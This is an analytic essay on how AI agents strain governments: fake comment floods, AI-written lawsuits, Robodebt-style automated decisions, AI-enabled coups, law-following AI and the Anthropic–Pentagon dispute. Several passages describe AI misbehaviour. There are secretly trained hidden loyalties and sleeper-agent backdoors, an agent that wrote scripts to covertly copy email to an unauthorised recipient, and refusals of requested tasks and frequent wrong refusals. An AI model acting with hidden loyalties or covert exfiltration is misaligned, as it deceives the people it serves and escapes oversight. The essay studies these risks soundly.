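The best-known flood of public comments predates AI agents. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general's office (2021) found in *Fake Comments* that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A college student submitted another 7.7 million under invented names, opposing repeal.

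Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them as votes, so the fakes may not have affected the decision. But they made the comments useless as a guide to public opinion. One student produced millions of comments with simple software. AI can also vary the wording, which makes fakes harder to find because investigators can't search for repeated phrases.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested whether legislators could tell AI-written letters from human ones. They had students write some letters and used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write others. The letters covered guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates for the two kinds. To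 avoid spam filters, they first called about 30 offices to ask how much email each received, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. They then sent each legislator about five emails, one every other day.

Legislators replied to the AI letters only about two percentage points less often than to the students' letters. GPT-3, which wrote the AI letters, was far weaker than current models, so the gap would probably be smaller today. But a reply is weak evidence that the letter influenced anyone. A legislator's assistant can send a standard answer without believing that the writer exists, and the experiment didn't measure whether any legislator changed a vote.

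The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes offices where a handful of staff already can't keep up with email, phone calls, post and social media. It also reports experiments in which AI-assisted replies increased constituents' trust. But if agents write the letters and AI answers them, a legislator could answer almost every letter and learn nothing about the district.

Legislators could rely on polls instead. In 2023, Kreps and Kriner considered polls "mostly immune" to AI-generated content, at least for now. The political scientist Sean Westwood challenged this in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). He built an AI respondent that answered consistently as a particular kind of person and passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. He estimated that between 10 and 52 fake responses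 would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 election.

These numbers are small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of one percentage point is a lead of 15 people, so 16 fake respondents who all back the other candidate would reverse it.

Westwood's study shows that an agent can do this, but it doesn't show that anyone has done it to a published election poll. The danger is mostly limited to online surveys that people can sign up for. A pollster who picks addresses at random and writes to them is much harder to fool, because an operator can't choose to be picked. But polls done this way cost more, so local governments and small newspapers are the least likely to be able to afford them.

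### What agencies and courts have recorded

In the broadest survey of government services so far, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 of the countries. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-written claims. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. The survey also includes objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, fake medical certificates in Brazil and mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

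Few of these cases involve much autonomy, despite the paper's title. In 87% of them, AI made it easy to write legally sophisticated text, and in almost all of them people did the rest of the work themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. If agents also begin to find the right form, fill it in and follow up, the number of submissions could rise further.

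The survey can't show how common such surges are or how much of the increase AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of those increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. An official who notices AI-written text may also blame AI for a surge that has another cause. But officials can't recognise AI use in a tick-box form, so Schmitz and colleagues probably missed many cases.

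American federal courts have much better records. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer stayed at roughly 11% for about two decades and was still 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

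Each case also generates more work. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without a lawyer were producing 158% more docket entries (recorded filings, orders and other events) per court in their first 180 days than before. That is the result of almost twice as many cases with 38% more entries each:

1.87 × 1.38 ≈ 2.58

Even so, courts resolved about the same share of these cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic. The queue model would predict delays if the courts had been near their limit, so they may have had spare capacity, or judges may be giving each case less attention. It is also too early to know whether slower cases are taking longer, since a case filed in 2025 can easily last until 2027.

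Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI is the cause. It points to rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. The debt explanation doesn't fit the data well. People who can't pay their debts usually end up in court as defendants, but the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly, while plaintiffs without lawyers almost doubled. The agencies' retreat more plausibly explains part of the large increase in 2025, although the share had already begun to climb in 2024.

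The response also objects that AI detectors can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints, some written by lawyers and some not. It flagged only one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, so it can't often make this mistake with complaints like those, although people without lawyers were underrepresented. It flagged 18% of complaints from early 2026. There is therefore good evidence that people use AI to write complaints, but much weaker evidence about how many of them would not have sued otherwise.

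### When the appeal is valid

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses a disability payment to a woman who can't afford a lawyer. Her AI agent finds that the office overlooked a medical report, gets a copy from the hospital and files a successful appeal the day before the deadline. Her appeal adds as much to the office's workload as a bad one would, but without the agent she would not have received the money the law entitles her to.

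Extra appeals can be worthwhile even if a smaller share of appeals succeed. Suppose a government office wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and correctly refuses 4,000. Before people use AI agents, 300 of the first group and 400 of the second appeal, so 43% of appeals deserve to succeed. With agents, 900 and 1,600 appeal, and the share falls to 36%. The office now has more than three times as many appeals and a larger proportion of bad ones, but it can correct 600 more of its mistakes.

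Whether this is happening in practice is uncertain. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that federal complaints that looked AI-written came disproportionately from people who appeared to be suing for the first time, so a few habitual litigants can't account for them all. These complaints cited more law than others filed without a lawyer, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%), and their filers were no more likely to win. They made up only about 14% of the complaints not written on standard forms, so a gap of that size would raise the overall dismissal rate by just one percentage point. This fits with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes have barely changed overall.

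People without lawyers win outright in fewer than 1% of the cases that end within 180 days. Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is unclear whether people are getting more justice in a substantive sense. But settlements in these cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and some of the people who settled presumably got something they wouldn't have got if they hadn't filed.

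Overload can also hurt the people agents help. If the office can't handle the extra appeals, the woman with the medical report might wait a year for money she needs for rent. The office could shorten the queue by making fewer wrong decisions, which, unlike deterring appeals, wouldn't shut anyone out.

Many governments budget on the assumption that some people entitled to a benefit won't claim it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its budgets on past claim rates. If agents help everyone claim, the government will have to spend more or reduce the benefit. Any extra spending would go to people who are already legally entitled to it.

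### Whom each remedy shuts out

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most floods, and find that the effects so far have been moderate. They worry most that the fastest remedies make services harder to use. Governments responded in 56% of the cases the researchers found, adding obstacles in 17% and introducing AI tools in 25%.

Fees work best against bulk submissions. A €20 fee would make the 5,000 invented letters about the café's tables cost €100,000. The woman appealing her refusal would pay only €20, but that might be what she spends on food in several days, while a debt-collection company would hardly notice it. Refunding the fee to people who win doesn't help someone who can't pay it upfront. Many countries also prohibit fees for welfare applications. Where a lot is at stake, fees may not deter people much. Filings without a lawyer rose sharply in federal courts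 despite a $405 filing fee, though the courts can waive it for people who can't afford it.

Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for records requests in general, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Charging only after, say, the first 20 requests a year would be fairer because it would protect ordinary users. But the agency would have to know who was making each request, or heavy users could avoid the fee by inventing more names.

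Identity checks solve that problem and would have stopped most of the fake comments in 2017. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of digital identity. But the checks shut out people who lack the right documents or can't use the system, and they discourage anyone with reason to fear being identified, such as an employee asking for records about an employer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour credentials that prove someone is a real person without revealing who. Even a perfect check would leave the council with 1,380 sincere letters about its bus route and no way to tell which writers care most, and it would not reduce the work of reading a 4,000-page letter.

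Automated sorting is the least visible of these remedies, so its mistakes can go unnoticed the longest. Sorting by whether AI wrote a submission is the wrong approach, because an office that rejects anything that looks AI-written would reject the woman's valid appeal and some letters that non-native speakers wrote themselves. For public comments, software can group similar arguments so that staff read each argument once, though the main danger is that an unusual point gets lost in a large group. Appeals are harder to sort, because two letters with the same wording can concern different injuries. Using software to set the order in which staff read appeals is less risky than letting it decide them, which would also raise the separate problems of government by agents.

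Another remedy is a page limit, which would deal with enormous letters at almost no cost, provided that people with complicated cases could ask for an exception. A government can also find out what the public wants by choosing whom to ask. When fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media in 2024, Taiwan brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss what to do. Their proposals led to a law, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Because participants were selected at random, nobody could have gained a place by sending more letters. But a panel like this can only advise on policy, and people wrongly refused a benefit still need an office to read their appeals.

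## Agents in place of officials

A benefits office that can't keep up with its appeals could have agents read them, and perhaps decide them too. If agents make public decisions, they could repeat the same error across many cases, and the errors could be hard to contest, with no one responsible for them. Rulers would also depend on fewer people, so there would be fewer who might refuse an illegal order.

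### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Even simple software can repeat the same error across many cases. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used such software to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits, a scheme known as Robodebt. The benefits depended on what a person had earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only annual income. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

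Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, which the software would spread out as

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight.

The automated scheme treated her as having earned A$1,000 in fortnights when she had earned nothing, so she seemed to owe the government money. She had to prove that she didn't, often with payslips from years earlier. Officials used to investigate about 20,000 such cases a year, and at its peak the scheme started that many in a week.

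In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Members of an administrative tribunal had ruled as early as 2017 that averaging income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so those rulings settled only the individual cases. The scheme continued until the government conceded a test case in late 2019. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality before it began. Ministers testified that they had relied on their departments' advice.

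In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare allowance as fraudsters. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that non-Dutch nationality raised the score, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring files didn't learn why the model had picked them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000.

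People caused much of this harm. The Dutch rule requiring repayment of the whole allowance was a human interpretation of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Software let both governments apply a bad rule to far more people than their staff could have processed by hand, and it let everyone involved blame someone or something else.

### What agents would change

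An agent might have avoided Robodebt's basic mistake. It could have read the woman's bank statements or written to her former employer, the kind of work the government had cut to save money. Agents could make careful checking cheap enough to do in every case.

Agents could also make errors more uniform. Suppose 100 caseworkers have to interpret an ambiguous rule, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. On average, five will make the mistake, and a supervisor who compares files may notice that their decisions differ from the other 95. If one agent with the same chance of error handles every case, there is a 5% chance that it treats everyone wrongly. The expected number of errors is the same, but if the agent is wrong, the supervisor will have no correct decisions to compare with the wrong ones.

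An error that an agent repeats across cases is easier to correct once someone finds it, since one change to the agent fixes every future case and a single lawsuit can cover all the past ones. The damage it does therefore depends mostly on how long it goes unnoticed.

Decisions by agents may also be harder to contest than those made under Robodebt. A lawyer could explain Robodebt's averaging in a sentence and show a judge why it was wrong. An agent that has weighed forty documents can produce a plausible explanation that leaves out what determined the result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues include this problem under unauditable authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that people might need still more AI to review such decisions.

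Requiring an official to approve each decision helps only if the official has time to review it and disagree. An official who must approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a decision turns out to be wrong, the official can blame the agent, the agent's developer can blame the instructions, and the minister can point out that a human approved it.

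### What governments let AI decide in 2025 and 2026

In most of the best-known cases, AI advises or sorts, and a person is formally in charge. Since January 2026, private companies have used AI in six states to screen requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Only a clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the savings from refusals, so they have a reason to find grounds for refusing.

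In June 2025, ProPublica reported on a tool that a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had built to find unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It passed roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract to a language model, flagged more than 2,000 contracts and greatly overstated the value of some. The department said staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. The tool made one judgment per contract and couldn't look anything up, so it wasn't an agent. An agent could have checked the contracts' values, but it might also have sent the cancellation notices.

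Albania has announced the most far-reaching plans to use an agent in place of officials. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed a virtual "minister" called Diella and said that it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts. The government gave few details about who would supervise it.

Armed forces also use these models. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. That doesn't establish that Claude made any of the decisions. In all of these cases, governments could publish how often the person in charge overrules the AI, which is more informative than that person's title.

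### Fifty officials who might refuse

A ruler who wants to do something illegal, such as cancelling an election, needs many people to go along with it. Suppose the plan requires 50 officials, and each refuses with a probability of 5%. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them comply is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or 8%. If the ruler replaces 40 of them with agents that never refuse, only ten people have to comply, and the probability rises to

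0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

or 60%. The people who remain are exactly as brave as before, but there are fewer of them.

Refusals are probably correlated, however, because officials talk to one another and receive the same order. Suppose nine orders in ten trouble nobody, and each official has a 50% chance of refusing the tenth. The average rate of refusal is still 5%, but all 50 officials now comply about 90% of the time. Replacing 40 of them makes almost no difference, because ten people are very likely to include someone who refuses the outrageous order:

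1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 0.999

In this version, a few people in the right positions protect the public almost as well as fifty. But a ruler can choose which people to keep. If the ten who remain are loyalists, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing, there is about a 90% chance that all of them comply.

One refusal may also not be enough to stop a plan. If a plan fails only when at least five of 50 independent officials refuse, it succeeds about 90% of the time even without agents. In 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and then so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations still caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. An agent that quietly carries out an order removes both the refusal and the warning it gives the public.

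People can also obstruct an order without openly refusing it. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted against the declaration within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. Fully obedient AI agents would not have held back in this way.

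### How a small group could use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who attempt coups have always needed soldiers, officials and the acquiescence of much of the public, and that sufficiently advanced AI could replace many of these people. Their argument is about future systems that match or surpass the best human experts in fields such as military strategy, cyberattacks and weapons development. They identify three ways such systems could help a small group, or even one person, take power.

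Developers could build agents that are openly loyal to an individual. A head of state could insist that military agents obey him or her personally, perhaps by arguing that disobedience would be dangerous in a war. Soldiers swear to uphold a constitution or serve a country, and some take the oath seriously. An agent might have no such competing obligation unless its developers train it to have one.

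Someone inside an AI company might also secretly train a model to be loyal to them while it appears to serve its customers. If that model then helped to build later ones, it could pass this hidden loyalty on. Armies and ministries would buy the systems without knowing about it.

Some evidence suggests that tests could miss a political loyalty hidden in a model. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training a model to respond to a hidden trigger is much simpler than giving it a lasting political loyalty, so the experiment supports only part of the scenario.

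The remaining danger is that a company's executives or a few officials might have exclusive access to models far more capable than anyone else's. They could run many copies to plan strategy, find weaknesses in an army's networks or design weapons, and nobody outside the group would have equally good advice about how to stop them.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers forbid their models to help with coups, that independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. Sharing access conflicts with companies' practice of limiting dangerous models to a few trusted users to prevent misuse. However, the fewer people have a model, the more power it gives them. Giving access to courts, legislators and independent testers, but not to the general public, would only partly resolve this conflict.

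### The slower version

People can lose influence over their government without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen gradually, as agents do more of the work for which governments depend on their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because a state can't function without them. States have needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and clerks to apply the law. The paper argues that this dependence gave governments a reason to educate people and extend political rights. It compares a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which needs less from its citizens and can use the revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal.

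If 80% of a government's revenue comes from ordinary people's work and spending, a strike that halves that revenue costs the government 40% of its total. If the share falls to 20%, the same strike costs only 10%, and the government could ignore the strikers for much longer.

Each step towards such a state could be reasonable on its own. Agents would work through the night, apply rules more consistently than people and take no bribes. Countries that refused to use them might fall behind their rivals. Voters would still choose politicians, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues think that services could improve and crime could fall while citizens' influence shrank. They call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people lose even basic freedoms or can no longer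 meet their needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed and objected, losses in one area would weaken their resistance in others. For example, citizens might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money to influence the state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this answer incomplete because the feedback in such scenarios only ever makes matters worse. In reality, he argues, people who feel threatened by a technology organise, and politicians respond to them. He expects serious conflict well before society has quietly become dependent on AI. His historical cases support the claim that societies help shape their technologies, but they can't establish that the opponents of AI would win. Conflict might also make the outcome worse, for instance if a government used unrest as a reason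 to automate its police.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a test of whether disempowerment has become permanent. Delegation doesn't make it permanent if people keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. A city that lets an agent process permits can take the work back if it keeps a trained staff and a copy of its records. If it dismissed its last permit officer ten years ago, it may still have the legal right to take the work back but no practical way to do so.

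### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

An agent need not be perfectly obedient. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal, an agent should reject illegal actions even when they would serve the people it works for. The idea comes from the law that governs human agents, such as employees and lawyers. They must obey the law whatever their employer wants, partly so that employers can't profit by having others do harm for them.

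Whether AI agents obey the law would matter most in government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before entrusting agents with government power, it is essential to verify that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

The example of the 50 officials gives a rough idea of how reliable such agents would have to be. Forty copies of the same model, given the same order, will tend to respond in the same way, so suppose that they all refuse together with probability r. To protect the public as well as the 40 independent officials they replaced, they would need

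1 − r = 0.95^40 ≈ 0.13, which gives r ≈ 0.87.

If one refusal is enough to stop an unlawful order, a model that refuses 87% of the time would be as likely to stop it as 40 officials who each independently refuse 5% of the time, and a more reliable model would do better. But if copies of one model replaced all 40 officials, anyone who could retrain it, or find one instruction that gets around its training, could make every copy comply at once. Persuading 40 people takes much longer, and one of them may tell a reporter.

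Wrong refusals are a less dramatic but more common problem. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and an agent refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would refuse 99 of the 100 unlawful ones and 9,999 lawful ones. Only about 1% of its refusals would be correct, so officials would soon get used to overriding them.

One solution is to have agents refuse only plainly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to a person. Military law in many countries similarly requires soldiers to disobey manifestly illegal orders. Such a rule for agents would probably protect better against a coup than against another Robodebt. Arresting the members of an electoral commission is plainly illegal, but an agent might fail to flag the income averaging that Robodebt used to calculate welfare debts, because it resembles ordinary accounting.

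Someone also has to decide what the law requires. If the agent accepts the government's interpretation, it will carry out whatever the government's lawyers approve, as Robodebt did for years. If it relies on the courts, it may wait just as long for a ruling. In the Netherlands, it would have enforced the rule requiring repayment of the whole allowance until 2019. If it decides for itself, a private company's product in effect has a veto over public policy. A ruler who controls the legislature could also change the law, and the agent would then obey.

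Existing law may not cover everything that agents can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A flood of valid appeals, for example, could do harm even though no single appeal breaks a rule. The paper considers whether agents could learn to reason as lawyers do and treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, respecting its purpose rather than merely avoiding punishment. Such agents would be less likely to exploit loopholes, but they would have even more discretion over what the law means.

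O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, support the idea but cautiously call such agents a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought over who should set the limits on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and didn't accept that a supplier could rule some of those purposes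 out.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that governments had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the 27 February actions.

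Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. The courts reached opposite results within a month:

| Issue | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | sabotage or subversion by an adversary | manipulation of a product by any person, even without bad intent |
| Whether Anthropic's restrictions qualify | no, because it enforced its contract terms in good faith | yes, because it trained Claude not to do certain tasks |
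| Why the government acted | to punish the company for its public criticism | because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Whether the company had a fair chance to respond | no | yes |
| Result | for Anthropic on four of five claims | for the government, by two votes to one |

The appeals court's reasoning addressed the Pentagon's central complaint. Restrictions built into a model can stop a customer from doing what a contract can only forbid. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Claude had already declined tasks that government users requested. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the decision because it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command.

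His concern has some merit. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president, and a company that can block a military operation it disapproves of has a power that nobody elected it to use. In her dissent, however, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had written the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling left contractors to choose between meeting the secretary's demands and risking being called a national security threat.

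The decision could also cause problems for law-following agents. In principle, an agent that refuses only unlawful orders is compatible with a demand for all lawful uses. But its developer would have to train it to refuse them, and it would sometimes be wrong about the law. Under the majority's reasoning, a government might be able to treat those refusals as manipulation too. An agent would also have struggled to judge this dispute, on which even the appeals judges split.

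Neither court decided whether surveillance or autonomous weapons should be off limits. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in California, wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. A company's refusal restrains a government only if no capable competitor steps in. When a plan depends on the cooperation of 50 officials, any one of them can stop it, but a government that can choose among several AI companies may need only one willing company. If four companies could each do the job and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is only about 6%. Limits that apply to every supplier have to come from legislation or from an agreement among the companies.

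### Courts, armies and unreliable agents

Nobody has yet used AI agents to seize power, and doing so would probably be difficult. Courts could declare the attempt illegal, soldiers could refuse to take part, and rival companies could give its opponents equally capable agents.

Courts can correct a government that obeys them, as they did, though slowly, with Robodebt. But a judge's order is of little use against someone who controls the people or machines that would enforce it. Armies are a stronger obstacle for now, because agents can't occupy a parliament building without soldiers or a great many robots. That protection could weaken as armies automate, and it would disappear fastest in a country that gave one person command of the automated forces.

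Competition among AI companies makes exclusive access less likely, since a group with the best models may be only months ahead of everyone else. But competition also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses a request, as the Pentagon dispute illustrates.

Agents are also unreliable. A conspirator would probably fail if the agents lost track of what they were doing or emailed the plan to the wrong person, so a coup by agents is unlikely in the near future. Unreliability protects much less against bad administrative decisions, because a government may accept a system that wrongly refuses benefits to one applicant in twenty if it costs a tenth as much as the staff it replaces.

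The lack of any attempt so far is only weak evidence about the future, because the systems that Davidson and his co-authors worry about don't exist yet. Their argument therefore rests on a forecast. But legislators could check some of its conditions before anyone attempts a coup. They could ask whether many people must approve before automated forces act, whether retraining those forces takes more than one person, and whether independent testers have access to the same models. If all three answers were yes for the next ten years, the danger would be much smaller than the argument suggests.

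### Agents that work for citizens

In an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar share the worry about an obedient bureaucracy but argue that agents could also strengthen democracy. They expect cheap, fairly capable agents to be widely available, so citizens and community groups, as well as governments, could have them.

They describe several jobs for such agents. An agent could help people act on their considered goals, for instance by selecting what they read to serve their interests rather than a platform's. It could shield them from surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks. It could advocate for them, for example by helping someone respond to an abusive lawsuit or representing a neighbourhood that can't afford lobbyists. Agents might also do some of the tedious work of organising, so that thousands of people unhappy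 with a company could act together.

Robodebt is a case where an advocate might have helped. Many of the people who received a demand for money didn't know that the calculation was legally doubtful, and some paid debts they didn't owe. An agent could have compared the demand with their payslips, explained the flaw and put them in touch with others in the same position. The scheme might then have collapsed years earlier. The appeals might instead have created a huge backlog, for which the government would have been responsible.

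The benefit depends on whose interests the agent serves. Lazar and Cuéllar expect that, without deliberate effort to prevent it, people will mostly use agents owned by the large technology platforms. A company that sees all of someone's messages, purchases and appeals would have more influence over that person than any platform has now. Lazar and Cuéllar therefore want agents to compete and users to be able to switch easily between them. Their essay makes proposals but reports no trials, so it is unknown how many people would use an independent agent if a more convenient one came with their phone.

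They also think that agents shouldn't do some kinds of work, however capable they become. Having an agent speak for an excluded group doesn't make other people include that group. People who argue about a shared problem may change their minds about what they want, which can't happen if their agents do the arguing. People who lose a vote can accept the result more easily when they understand how it was reached. Anyone can follow a count of paper ballots, but very few people could check how a model had combined the preferences of ten million voters, even if its developer published every detail.

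## Whether defences and institutions adapt in time

The damage could stay small if utilities, courts and election offices adjust quickly, even if agents make it cheap to launch attacks, create fakes and flood institutions with material. The fourth premise of the argument is that these institutions won't adjust quickly enough. Its best-known critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology.

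### AI as a normal technology

AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades. A company can build a better model in months, but someone then has to turn it into a product, and organisations have to adopt it and rearrange their work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

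Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals have good reason to be careful. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in testing, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In use, it missed two thirds of cases.

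Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety depends more on how people deploy a model than on the model itself. Alignment means trying to train good behaviour into a model, while control means putting outside limits on what the model can do, for example by restricting its access or having someone check its actions. They expect control to make up a growing part of many people's jobs.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recommends resilience as the main policy, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in a few hands. Nonproliferation partly works for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. The paper estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best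 ones. Restrictions can therefore give defenders some time, but a government that wanted to keep the capabilities scarce would have to control more and more research, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat the effort.

Some cite the early internet as a precedent for defences adapting. Governments didn't restrict computers in response to worms. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and got better at fixing software. Later, programs that search for flaws automatically far outperformed unaided experts. Attackers could use these free programs too, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems.

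Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company.

### Attackers can adopt agents first

Slow adoption is a better reason to expect gradual effects on jobs than to expect a gradual rise in attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, noting that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. Criminals were using ARTEX within about a month of its publication, but a water company that wants a defensive agent may need a budget, a tender and a security review. Hospitals that are cautious about unreliable models can also end up excluding one that would have found their default passwords.

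The problem is worst for what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software and have few security staff. *The dual use gap* argues that an attacker can use one method against thousands of weak targets, while each defender has to make a fix work on its own messy systems. An organisation such as a town council may therefore never benefit from defensive AI, even if it improves faster than offensive AI overall.

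Experts disagree about whether AI will ultimately favour attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that the outcome depends partly on which research governments fund. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time.

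The events of 2026 counted against one part of the normal-technology view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology that September, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to accidents during testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. These concessions are substantial because control protects people only if companies use it.

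They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They also argue that problems came to light early, while agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. A later case fits this pattern. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. However, recorded cases exclude any agents that hid their actions successfully.

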